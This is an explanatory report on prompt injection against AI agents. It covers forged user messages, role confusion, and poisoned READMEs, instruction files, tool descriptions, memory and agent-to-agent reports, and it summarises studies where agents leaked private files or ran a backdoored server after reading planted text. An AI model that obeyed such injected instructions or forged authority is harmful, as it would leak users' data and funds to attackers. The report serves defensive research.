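# Attacks through trusted-looking inputs that survive safety fixes to an AI agent's model

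## What a deployed agent reads, and where authority comes from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change files, send messages or move money. The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the host, collects the text the model reads and carries out the actions its output calls for. Companies now let agents read e-mail, web pages and shared documents, and much of that text comes from people the company has never dealt with. Some of those people write to steer the agent, and their most dangerous texts look as if they came from someone the agent should obey or believe. Developers can attack their own model to find such texts, inspect its internal activity, and retrain it. It is an open question whether these methods can eliminate the attacks, and the answer depends largely on what the attacker has faked.

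A mid-sized company might have an accounts agent that reads e-mail from suppliers, can change the bank details the company holds for them, and can pay invoices. Its user would be a clerk in the accounts department.

### How the host builds the context

The clerk types a request to deal with the new supplier mail. The host puts together the context, the single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model reads before each output. The system prompt comes first, with standing instructions from whoever set the agent up and a list of the tools it may use. If the agent has a memory, the host adds notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. The clerk's request comes last. The model outputs a tool call, a line in a fixed format that asks the host to open the inbox. The host opens it, appends the text of the e-mails to the context, and runs the model again. From this second turn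 onwards, the clerk's request and a stranger's e-mail are in the same sequence. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, describes this cycle as a feedback loop because the result of one action helps determine the next.

To keep them apart, the host gives every message a role. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and tool. If the host wrote these labels as plain text, anyone who can send an e-mail could forge one by typing it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), people knew of this danger as early as the creation of ChatGPT. Hosts therefore mark where each message begins and ends with special tokens that only the host can insert. In many formats, the token right after the opening special token is an ordinary word that names the role. If an e-mail contains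 characters that look like a special token, the software that turns text into tokens splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the real special token never occurs inside a message.

The context always shows who sent a piece of text, because the sender's role follows the most recent special token before it. Models do not reliably follow these labels and sometimes treat text as coming from a different role, an error researchers call role confusion.

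Even a correct label shows only where the host decided to put a piece of text. The October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the document that sets out how its models should behave, uses the user role both for what end users write and as "a catch-all" for other data that the model is meant to see. A user label therefore does not guarantee that a user typed the text. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's and Google's return tool output as a separate item, while Anthropic's puts it in a marked block inside a user message. The block still counts as tool output, so the model has to attend to the block's marking as well as the message's.

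### What the instruction hierarchy asks of the model

Labels only help if the model treats differently labelled text differently. The idea of training it to do so goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, all at OpenAI, argued that prompt injections and several other attacks had one cause: models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that models rank system instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in tool output.

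The ranking decides conflicts between instructions, but most lower-ranked instructions don't conflict with anything above them. A car dealer's sales bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not sell a car for one dollar because a customer orders it to. Wallace and colleagues called the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and built training data for each. For aligned instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse where that was impossible. They applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported robustness gains of up to 63%, and of up to 34% on attacks deliberately kept out of the training data. They also wrote that their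 models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking from three levels to five.

For web pages and tool output, Wallace and colleagues chose the simplest rule available and treated every instruction there as misaligned. The accounts agent could not do its job under that rule, because the company bought it to act on instructions that arrive in tool output, such as a supplier's request to update its bank details. Wallace and colleagues noted that a model that never follows lower-ranked instructions is safe from prompt injection but much worse at following instructions.

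Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool output has no authority by default, but a message with authority can delegate some to it. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to build a feature implicitly asks it to respect the instruction files in the project. The model has to judge how far that delegation extends. It should follow tool instructions that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. It should also consider the source. A file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than one in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Anthropic publishes a related ranking for its Claude models, which He and colleagues describe as explicitly non-strict.

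So text in the accounts agent's context can get authority in two ways. The host can give it a high-ranking label, or someone whose messages have that label can ask the agent to act on it. When the clerk asks the agent to deal with the supplier mail, every supplier gets some of the clerk's authority, enough to change its own bank details.

Labeling a message as coming from the user seems to strongly affect whether an agent acts on it. Researchers planted a request in a code repository to start a server with an openly visible backdoor. A coding agent running on GPT-5.5 read the request as file content, inspected the server and refused. In another run, the agent handed the task to a subagent, a second instance of the model with its own context, where the host entered the task as a user message. The subagent started the server. The label may not fully explain the difference, because the subagent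 also lacked the conversation history that had made the first agent cautious. But when the researchers added a separate reviewing model, it rated the action as high-risk and still allowed it on the ground that the user had explicitly approved it, although the only evidence of that approval was the label.

### Two frauds against the accounts agent

Prompt injection is text that someone places in what an agent reads to make it do something its user or operator did not ask for. Two frauds against the accounts agent fit this definition but have little else in common.

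In case A, an outsider sends the supplier inbox an e-mail written to look like a message from the clerk, asking the agent to pay money into the outsider's account. The outsider hopes the agent will mistake part of a tool message for a user message. This is a forged source, an input made to look as if it came from a different role or sender. The host has labelled the e-mail correctly, so the context contains evidence of the forgery.

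In case B, a criminal has taken over a real supplier's mailbox and uses it to send new bank details. The sender's address is genuine, the role label is correct, and the clerk did ask the agent to process mail like this. Only the account number is false. The attacker abuses a genuine source that the agent is right to consult. An honest supplier that had just changed banks might send the same e-mail word for word, so the model would read the same tokens in both situations.

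Case B doesn't fit narrower definitions of prompt injection well. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, defines prompt injection as malicious instructions, embedded in content, that override or redirect what the agent does. The e-mail in case B may only state that the supplier has changed banks, in which case the agent does its ordinary work on a false premise and no instruction is overridden. The Model Spec has an example closer to case B, in which a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The assistant should stop and ask, and it has a reason to because the page has instructions for staff to switch off two-factor authentication, whereas a new account number would not give it a similar reason for suspicion.

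In both cases, the attacker can only write text that the agent will read. The attacker cannot change the model's weights, the system prompt or the host, and so cannot insert a special token or alter a role label. Edelman and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can put text into a legitimate tool response. Shi and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who may also control the user's prompts and the tool descriptions. The break-in in case B happened at the supplier, and it only lets the criminal send the agent text from a genuine address.

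### Measuring attacks and fixing the model

Researchers measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task under a stated scoring rule. This rate is easy to misread without knowing how often the agent completes the same tasks when the user asks for them. Edelman and colleagues tested forged user messages against several models in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated office work and planted attacks, without filtering the injected text. Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task in 29.7% of attempts, about the same as the 28.6% when the actual user asked, so the low success rate doesn't show that the model resisted the forgery.

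The attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. OpenAI built an automated attacker that targets its browser agent. It proposes a text, receives a simulation of the agent's reasoning and reaction, and revises the text several times before choosing a final version. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist an adaptive attacker.

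A model-level fix changes the model's weights or internal processing, rather than the host or the agent's permissions. Developers use three methods to work towards such fixes. They red-team the agent, or attack it themselves, to find working attacks before outsiders do. They analyse its activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token, to catch it treating text as coming from the wrong source. They also retrain it to stop acting on such text.

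Researchers usually analyse activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from them, such as whether the model internally represents a passage as the user's words. If *h* is the list of activations for a token, the probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, with weights *w* and an offset *b* learned from labelled examples, and classifies the property as present when the result is above zero.

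A persistent path is a way of delivering input through which at least one attack still succeeds after the model-level fix. A retrained accounts agent might ignore every fraudulent e-mail its developers had collected, but the inbox would still be a persistent path if one new fraudulent e-mail succeeded. To close the path, the fix must also work against attacks that nobody has written yet.

Security researchers also use "persistent" to describe a malicious record that stays in an agent's memory. For example, the accounts agent might save a note with a false account number, which the host then pastes into every later session. He et al. found a worse variant in hosts that store an agent's long-running goals and scheduled tasks and later insert them as user messages. Text that first arrived as tool output then comes back with the user's authority. Deleting the record ends this kind of persistence,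 though the next e-mail can start it again. In this report, "persistent" means that some attack can still get in through the same route after the model is retrained, even if the agent's memory is empty.

### What OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre concede

In the same December 2025 post, OpenAI announced that it had just shipped a newly retrained model for its browser agent and wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company said that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees challenging, and that it aimed to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

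Two weeks earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published a similar warning, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the database its commands and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. His advice is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, above all by limiting what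 the system can do, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

Both of these are informed judgements, not proofs. David C's argument is about confusion between instructions and data, which is the problem in case A. Even there it is open to doubt, because a model that only predicts the next token can still learn to make its prediction depend on the special tokens, which the attacker cannot write. But nobody can guarantee that it will do so on every input. The comparison doesn't cover case B, because a database with flawless parameterised queries would store the criminal's account number just as it stores the supplier's.

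## How models decide who is speaking

In case A, an outsider's e-mail imitates the clerk, and the host correctly labels it as tool output. A model that relied on the label alone would never mistake the e-mail for the clerk's request, because outsiders can't forge the special tokens. Experiments published in 2026 indicate that current models also rely on a passage's wording, the formatting around it and its position in the context. Anyone who can send the agent an e-mail controls the wording and much of the formatting.

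The forged e-mail could succeed in two ways. The model might mistake it for the clerk's own words, which is role confusion, or it might recognise the e-mail as tool output and obey it anyway. The payment goes out in both cases, so researchers have to look at the model's activations to tell which happened.

### Reading the perceived speaker from the activations

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained linear probes, which they call role probes, to read which role a model assigns to each token. For training data, they took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and put each passage, word for word, under five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the role that reasoning models use for the working they write before an answer. Because the words were the same under every label, a probe could only learn what the label does to the activations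 of the text beneath it. In ordinary conversations, text under a user label nearly always sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could learn to spot questions and requests without learning anything about labels.

For a token with activations *h*, the probe computes a score for every role *r* and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ·*h* + *b*ₛ)

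Each role has its own weights *w*ᵣ and offset *b*ᵣ, and the sum runs over all the roles. A passage's user score is the average of P(user | *h*) over its tokens, and its reasoning and tool scores are calculated the same way. Ye and colleagues left out the activations of the label tokens. They kept only probes that could identify the roles in real conversations, which were not in the training data.

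Their first test used a short exchange about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the final answers. When the researchers deleted all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they put the whole exchange inside one user message, as if a user had pasted it in. The reasoning again scored 85%, and its user score was 2%.

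The result without labels is the most surprising, because the probes had learned to detect only labels. The reasoning still scores 83% without its label, so writing in that style must change the activations in much the same way as the label does. The result under the user label shows whether style or label has the stronger effect when the two conflict, at least in this conversation.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 real conversations and four open-weight models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, because one exchange with one model is weak evidence. They kept the users' messages and had each model write new replies, so that the assistant's text would be in that model's own style. This time they put each conversation inside a tool message, which is closer to case A. The users' text had a user score of 84% to 100% under its correct label and 76% to 88% under the tool label.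 Its tool score stayed below 20% in all four models. Changing the label lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points, so the label had a small effect.

The set-up may exaggerate the confusion, because each of these tool messages contained a whole dialogue, and the back-and-forth could itself have marked out the user's lines. When the researchers instead hid a single request in an encyclopedia page, the request scored 51% on the user role and 33% on the tool role, averaged over 100 attacks. That split is more even, but the wrong role still scored higher.

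For system text, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt about 100 tokens in. That prompt got a system score of around 5%, while unlabelled text at the start of the context scored close to 100%. They tested this only on gpt-oss-20b. Position would help an outside attacker less than the other cues, since the host always puts the system prompt ahead of any e-mail.

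### Does the confusion change what the agent does?

Ye and colleagues then made 1,000 attempts to get a gpt-oss-20b agent to send a file of credentials to an outside server while it was summarising a web page. They hid the same request in the page each time and changed only the text around it, using 212 framings. Some framings stated in plain words who was speaking, some imitated the message formatting of various models, and others were neutral. The researchers measured the user score over the request's tokens alone. The agent sent the file in 2% of the attempts with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest.

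Framings that attributed the request to the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by user score, so the score might predict success only because these framings work better. When the researchers fitted a regression that included both the user score and the role each framing claimed, the score still predicted success. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The regression did not control for everything else a framing might change. A framing that makes the request look more like the user's may also make it stand out more from the page, and either could get the agent to act. A related attack gives better evidence of cause, because text written like a model's own reasoning got models to fulfil requests they almost always refuse, while the same argument in ordinary prose mostly failed.

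The rise from 2% to 70% may also be steeper than it would be for other models, because gpt-oss-20b is easy to attack. In a separate test on 100 web pages, ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts against it and in at most 2% against five other OpenAI models. Ye and colleagues think those other models have memorised what common attacks look like but still can't identify who is speaking. The low success rates don't show whether this is true, because a model that recognises a suspicious request will refuse it whoever seems to be asking.

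### Comparing a forged request with a real one

Edelman and colleagues study role spoofing, in which injections use role confusion to impersonate the user. To test whether a model treats a forged user message like a real one, they also had the real user make the attacker's requests.

For each model, the experiment used more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office work. In the control runs, the user asked for one task and, once the agent had finished it, asked for the attacker's task. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the first task, and the attacker's request arrived inside a tool result, written and formatted to look like a new message from the user. The success rate of the injection runs was then divided by that of the control runs, so a ratio of 100% means the forged message worked as well as a real request from the user.

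They also built their own testbed of 24 tasks in five settings: bank accounts, documents, calendars, e-mail and climate control. Any task could serve as the user's or the attacker's. Each required the agent to look something up and then take one specific action, so the agent would leave a visible result whether it followed the forgery or ignored it. Without an attack, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time.

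| Model | Testbed, forged request | AgentDojo, forged request | AgentDojo, real user asks | AgentDojo ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
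| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | – | – | – |

The AgentDojo ratios run from 63.1% to 103.6%. Edelman and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 5's figure above 100% to chance and doubt that the model is really more likely to carry out forged requests than the user's. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forged requests about a third less often than the user's.

A company running an agent may care more about how often the attack works than about the ratio. The attack worked less often in AgentDojo (22.0% to 61.7%) than in the testbed, partly because some of AgentDojo's requests are plainly malicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and deleting the evidence. Models often refuse those even when the user asks. An attacker can choose a more ordinary request. The accounts agent pays invoices all day, so a forged request to pay one more would resemble the testbed's tasks, where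 five of the six models followed at least 98.5% of the forgeries. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed 72.5%, but it did not show the same resistance in AgentDojo.

In these tests, Edelman and colleagues let the injected text reach the model with every character intact, which favors the attacker. Many hosts escape tool output first, which means they rewrite characters such as line breaks and quotation marks so that the text can't imitate the surrounding format. AgentDojo normally escapes its tool output by putting it in YAML, a common format for structured data. With this escaping on, GPT-5.4 still carried out forged requests 86.6% as often as the user's, while the attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed. The researchers then had the host write its tool output as JSON, another structured format, and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks in the attack. Under JSON, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4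 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. A model that identified speakers by their special tokens would have no reason to resist the attacks under YAML but not under JSON. Those tokens are equally reliable in both formats, because the attacker could not insert a real one in any of the tests.

### Cues in the wording and cues in the formatting

The forgeries in these tests imitated both the user's writing style and the host's formatting. To find out how much each contributes, Edelman and colleagues distinguish content cues from structure cues. Content cues are in the message itself. For example, a short instruction probably comes from a user, and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. Structure cues are the tokens around a message that seem to mark its beginning and identify its sender. The host's special tokens are a structure cue that outsiders can't forge, but a model may also respond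 to imitations of them.

Their test, "Who Said What", asks the model only about the speaker, without the agent's tasks. The researchers put a conversation in the context, pick a snippet that occurs only once, and ask the model whether the message containing it was a tool result. They compare the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" and check whether the more likely answer is correct. To test content cues, they merge several real messages from different speakers into one, so that a passage sits under the wrong speaker's label with no fake formatting around it. To test structure cues, they fill the messages with random web text, so that the wording gives no hint of the sender, and add imitation formatting. They try several imitations on each model and report the most effective one, because a determined attacker would use it.

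Fake structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than fake structure alone. The scores changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that models differ than of how any two models rank. Edelman and colleagues don't claim that a given model uses the same mix of cues in every context.

This complicates Ye and colleagues' view that models decide who is speaking mostly by style. Several of the framings that scored highest in their agent experiment imitated chat formatting, which Edelman and colleagues would count as structure. A developer who trains a model to disregard a user-like tone in tool output may therefore leave it as vulnerable to fake formatting as before.

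### What models follow when nobody is forging anything

Models also have to choose between speakers when all the labels are accurate, and these choices show which cues influence them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave contradictory instructions, such as different naming styles for the same data field, to 14 open-weight models from three families (Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and OpenAI's gpt-oss). They kept the wording the same and separately varied an instruction's position, its role, and whether a line of text named its source. The percentages below are shares of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

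| Family | Later of two instructions from user, tool or memory wins | Operator's instruction wins when placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 mostly follows whichever instruction comes last, while gpt-oss mostly follows the developer message, which holds its operator's instructions. Qwen 3.5 is in between. The gpt-oss figures somewhat overstate how often the models follow the operator, because they leave out replies in which the model did nothing. With those included, gpt-oss-120b follows the operator's instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%. For an agent built on Qwen 3, the order of the context already favours an attacker, since the supplier's e-mail arrives after both the system prompt and the clerk's request.

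Message boundaries affect how models respond. When two contradictory lines appeared in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. Splitting the lines into two messages reduced that share by 20 to 61 percentage points.

The role can matter a good deal too. When Laddha and colleagues placed the operator's instruction last, the gpt-oss models followed it 88% of the time as a developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time as a user message with the same words plus a line naming the operator. This is hard to reconcile with Ye and colleagues' strongest claim, that to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it. The results may differ because Laddha and colleagues used bare one-line instructions that could have come from anyone, while Ye and colleagues used text that sounded strongly like one speaker and put it under another speaker's label. Both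 results would make sense if the label is a weak cue that prevails only when the wording gives no hint of who is speaking.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, also found that some models respond to the role. They gave eight models two contradictory instructions about style or format, either both in one user message or split between the system and user messages. Moving an instruction into the system message made Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, follow it 45 points more often. For gpt-oss-20b the gain was 20 points. Two of Meta's Llama models followed the instruction 26 and 29 points less often. The findings of Laddha and colleagues suggest that at least part of this drop came from losing the advantage of being the first line in a shared message, rather than from a preference for disobeying the system prompt. Within the Gemma 4 family, the benefit of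 the system message grew with model size. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports a related effect, in which changing only the role tag around a piece of text affected whether models flagged an error in it.

None of these experiments on conflicting instructions measures role confusion directly, because a model may correctly identify who gave an instruction and still follow a conflicting one. The experiments do show that labels affect behaviour, so the models can evidently detect them.

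### A rule that a small model could follow

Edelman and colleagues argue that telling speakers apart is an easy task, and they support this with a proof. They construct a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, with only two attention layers, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens. Every message in their simplified format begins with a start token and a role word. The first layer records, for each token, whether a start token comes directly before it. The second layer looks back for the latest role word with that mark. It does this by giving every earlier position *j* a score and attending almost entirely to the highest:

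score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ + η*f*ⱼ)

Here *n*ⱼ is 1 if the token is the word "user" or "tool" and 0 otherwise. The term *s*ⱼ is close to 1 if a real start token comes directly before the token, and *f*ⱼ is close to 1 if an imitation does. The term κ*j* gives more weight to recent positions. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much imitations count. For a context of at most *T* tokens, the construction sets β to 2κ*T*.

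Suppose η is 0 and the accounts agent is reading the forged e-mail. The real label, the word "tool" after a real start token, gets 2β from the second part of the score. The forged label, the word "user" after an imitation start token, gets only β. The forged label comes later in the context, but recency can add at most κ*T*, which is half of β, so the real label still scores higher and the model attributes the e-mail to a tool. If η is 1, the forged label also gets 2β and scores higher because it is more recent, so the model attributes the e-mail to the clerk.

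When η is 0, the network identifies the sender of the preceding message in every conversation up to length *T*, whatever text the attacker has put inside it. Real language models have far more layers, so their mistakes must come from having learned a different rule rather than from a lack of capacity.

The same formula suggests why. In a conversation without imitations, *f*ⱼ is 0 everywhere, and η drops out of the score. A network that ignores imitations and one that treats them as genuine give the same outputs, so training on such conversations can't favour one over the other. A rule based on wording also fits this data well, because the text under a user label nearly always sounds like a user. These rules give different results only when someone forges a message, so training without forgeries doesn't push a model towards the right one.

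The proof shows that suitable weights exist in an idealised format, but not that training would find them in a large model that is learning many other things at once. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eliminate this kind of spoofing in future models by adding forged messages to the training data. They also warn that a model could learn to handle the added examples without learning the rule.

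## False instructions from sources the agent is meant to trust

A model that never confused one speaker with another would still pay the criminal in case B, because the false account number comes from a source the model is supposed to consult.

Agents have to rely on many sources to do their jobs. A coding agent, for example, follows a project's installation guide, reads descriptions of its tools, consults notes it saved last week and takes reports from other agents. More people can write to these sources than the user is likely to realise.

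### Documentation and instruction files

A software project's README file explains how to install it, so a user who asks an agent to install the project is asking it to follow that file. An attacker can put instructions in a README by publishing their own project or by proposing a change that another project's maintainers accept without reading closely. The attacker can then try to direct an agent that has access to the user's files and network.

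Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, measured how often this works. They took 500 GitHub README files, split evenly among five programming languages, and added instructions to leak a private file, disguised as part of the setup. They gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server. Each result is an average over three random samples of 200 files. The agent leaked the data in up to 85% of attempts, and neither the programming language nor the position of the instruction made much difference.

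The researchers tested other models in a simulation and counted an attack as successful if the agent called a function that would have leaked data. Attacks on Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 46% to 79% of attempts. All the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would comply.

Kao and colleagues conclude that agents can't distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate setup guidance, but their results only partly support this. Installing software hardly ever requires sending a private file to a stranger, so the instruction itself was evidence of an attack, and the agent sometimes responded to it as such. In small trials of seven attempts each, the agent copied the file to a remote server six times but e-mailed it only once. The researchers think it had learned to be careful with e-mail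 but not with file operations. If so, further training could plausibly make it careful with both.

Human readers did no better. Fifteen participants each reviewed three of the altered files, and none identified the planted instruction as suspicious. Their task was only to improve the clarity of the text, so they might have found more if told to look for attacks.

Some projects also include a file called AGENTS.md, which contains standing instructions for coding agents. In October 2026, the security vendor Forever Security said it had found a malicious one in a customer's downloads folder. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious code package and give away session tokens, which let whoever holds them act as the logged-in user. Forever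 Security could not determine how the file got there, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser save it. The company says it stopped the attack before any real damage. It also says it reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, though TechRadar gives no success rate.

Forever Security's argument that there is nothing to patch because the agents are working as designed seems too strong for this case. Under OpenAI's own Model Spec, models should trust a file in a downloads folder less than one in the project's directory, so the location was a reason for suspicion. An instruction file inside a project the user had chosen to work on would not give the agent that clue. If that file listed the malicious package among the software to install, the agent would have to know the package was malicious to avoid installing it, and this one had apparently gone unnoticed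 for two years.

### Tool descriptions

A model needs a description of a tool before it can call it. Many hosts connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which the server that provides a tool also supplies its name, description and parameters, which the host puts in the model's context. The tool's publisher writes the description, and the model has to rely on it because it has no other guide to using the tool. *The Model Context Problem* explains that a publisher can therefore hide instructions in the description of a harmless-looking tool, while the user may see only something like a calculator. Researchers call this tool poisoning. It gives the attacker influence over everything else the agent can reach, including files unrelated to the tool.

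MCPTox, an early benchmark from August 2025, tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against several models, and 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable, OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to do worse, and *The Model Context Problem* attributes this to their greater skill at following instructions. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

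A publisher can also change a tool after the user has approved it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which reports an analysis by the vendor Noma Security, compares MCP servers with skills, which are files of written instructions that teach an agent to do a task. A host set to use the latest version of a server downloads any new version whenever the agent loads, while a skill usually stays the same until someone updates it by hand. However, a tool call leaves a record that defenders can check. Defenders can also see when an agent loads a skill, but they can only guess which later actions the skill caused.

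In November 2026, another vendor, Ox Security, published a count of suspicious components from its analysis of 542,207 pieces of open-source software between July and October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code when installed or loaded, and 44% contained instructions to send data out. These are shares of components that Ox already considered suspicious, so they don't measure how common such components are or how often agents obey them. But they suggest that checking only for malicious code would miss many of the bad skills.

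Ox also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Changes after approval can therefore explain only a minority of these cases, and comparing a tool with its earlier versions would have caught few of them.

### Stored memory

An agent's notes should be among its safest sources, since only the agent writes them. But it writes them about things it has read. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied attackers who can't touch the memory directly or pose as the user, and can only place text where the agent will read it. They describe four ways for such text to end up in memory:

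- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the text seems relevant.
- The host has the agent summarise a long session, and the text survives into the summary.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes a step the attacker supplied.

Only the first of these needs an instruction to save anything. In the other three, the model judges what is worth keeping.

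The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They checked whether the attacker's message reached the memory and, if it did, whether it affected the agent's response to a related request in a new session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw saves it | OpenClaw saves and later follows it | HERMES saves it | HERMES saves and later follows it |
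|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| An instruction triggered by the user's agreement | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| A repeated message that seems important | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| A false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| A harmful step in a saved procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 36.0% |

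The two agents run on the same model, so the large gap between them must come from their hosts and prompts. HERMES saves notes more readily and puts them into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its notes only when the agent decides to search them.

In HERMES, a stranger's text is labeled as external when the agent first reads it, but it has the highest-ranking label in the context once it is in the system prompt. He and colleagues found that hosts similarly raise the rank of saved goals when they reinsert them as user messages. If the host did not record where a note came from, a later session may contain no evidence of its origin, and retraining would not help the model find it. The model's best chance to stop the attack is before it saves the note.

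Dash and colleagues used only one model, so other models might save or follow fewer of these messages. In some of the tests, they also placed the text directly in the context, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that poisoning remains effective across several families of open and closed models. The defences it tested, which check notes as the agent saves them, were much less effective against attacks that did more than simply corrupt a record.

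A company's database can act as a shared memory that even more people can write to. Help Net Security describes an attack known as ForcedLeak, in which someone submitted instructions through a public web form and the instructions became part of a customer record at Salesforce, a maker of sales software. When an employee asked the company's agent to process the record, the agent treated its contents as authoritative, looked up sensitive records and sent them out. The database stored the record as a genuine sales lead, even though anyone on the internet could have written it.

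### Messages from other agents

A company might split the accounts agent into two, with one agent reading the mail and another making the payments. The paying agent never sees the mail, so it has to rely on the reading agent's reports. If an attacker misleads the reading agent, the paying agent receives the false account number in a report from a source it trusts, without the original message's wording or address, which might have raised doubts.

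The host may also give the message more authority than it deserves, as when the coding agent's host passed a planted task to a subagent under a user label. A better label could correct that mistake, but it would not help if the reading agent accurately reported a wrong number from the supplier's e-mail, because the labels would already be correct.

### False claims that contain no instruction

Most of the attacks so far give the agent an instruction, but the e-mail in case B only has to contain a false claim.

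*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for police and other investigators who use language models to examine seized devices. A suspect can plant a false claim, such as a doctored photo location, which can mislead both people and models, or an instruction, which only the model will follow. The boundary is not always clear. If a note says that a file has been verified as irrelevant, a human examiner would treat it as a claim to check, while a model might treat it as an order to skip the file.

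Many defences look for instructions, so a false claim gives them little to detect. One detector, DataSentinel, adds its own instruction and raises an alarm if the input overrides it. Breitinger and colleagues point out that a plain false statement overrides nothing, so it triggers no alarm. Dash and colleagues tested other filters, and the best of them, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks with conspicuous signs such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content, including false facts. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not improve the 43% figure.

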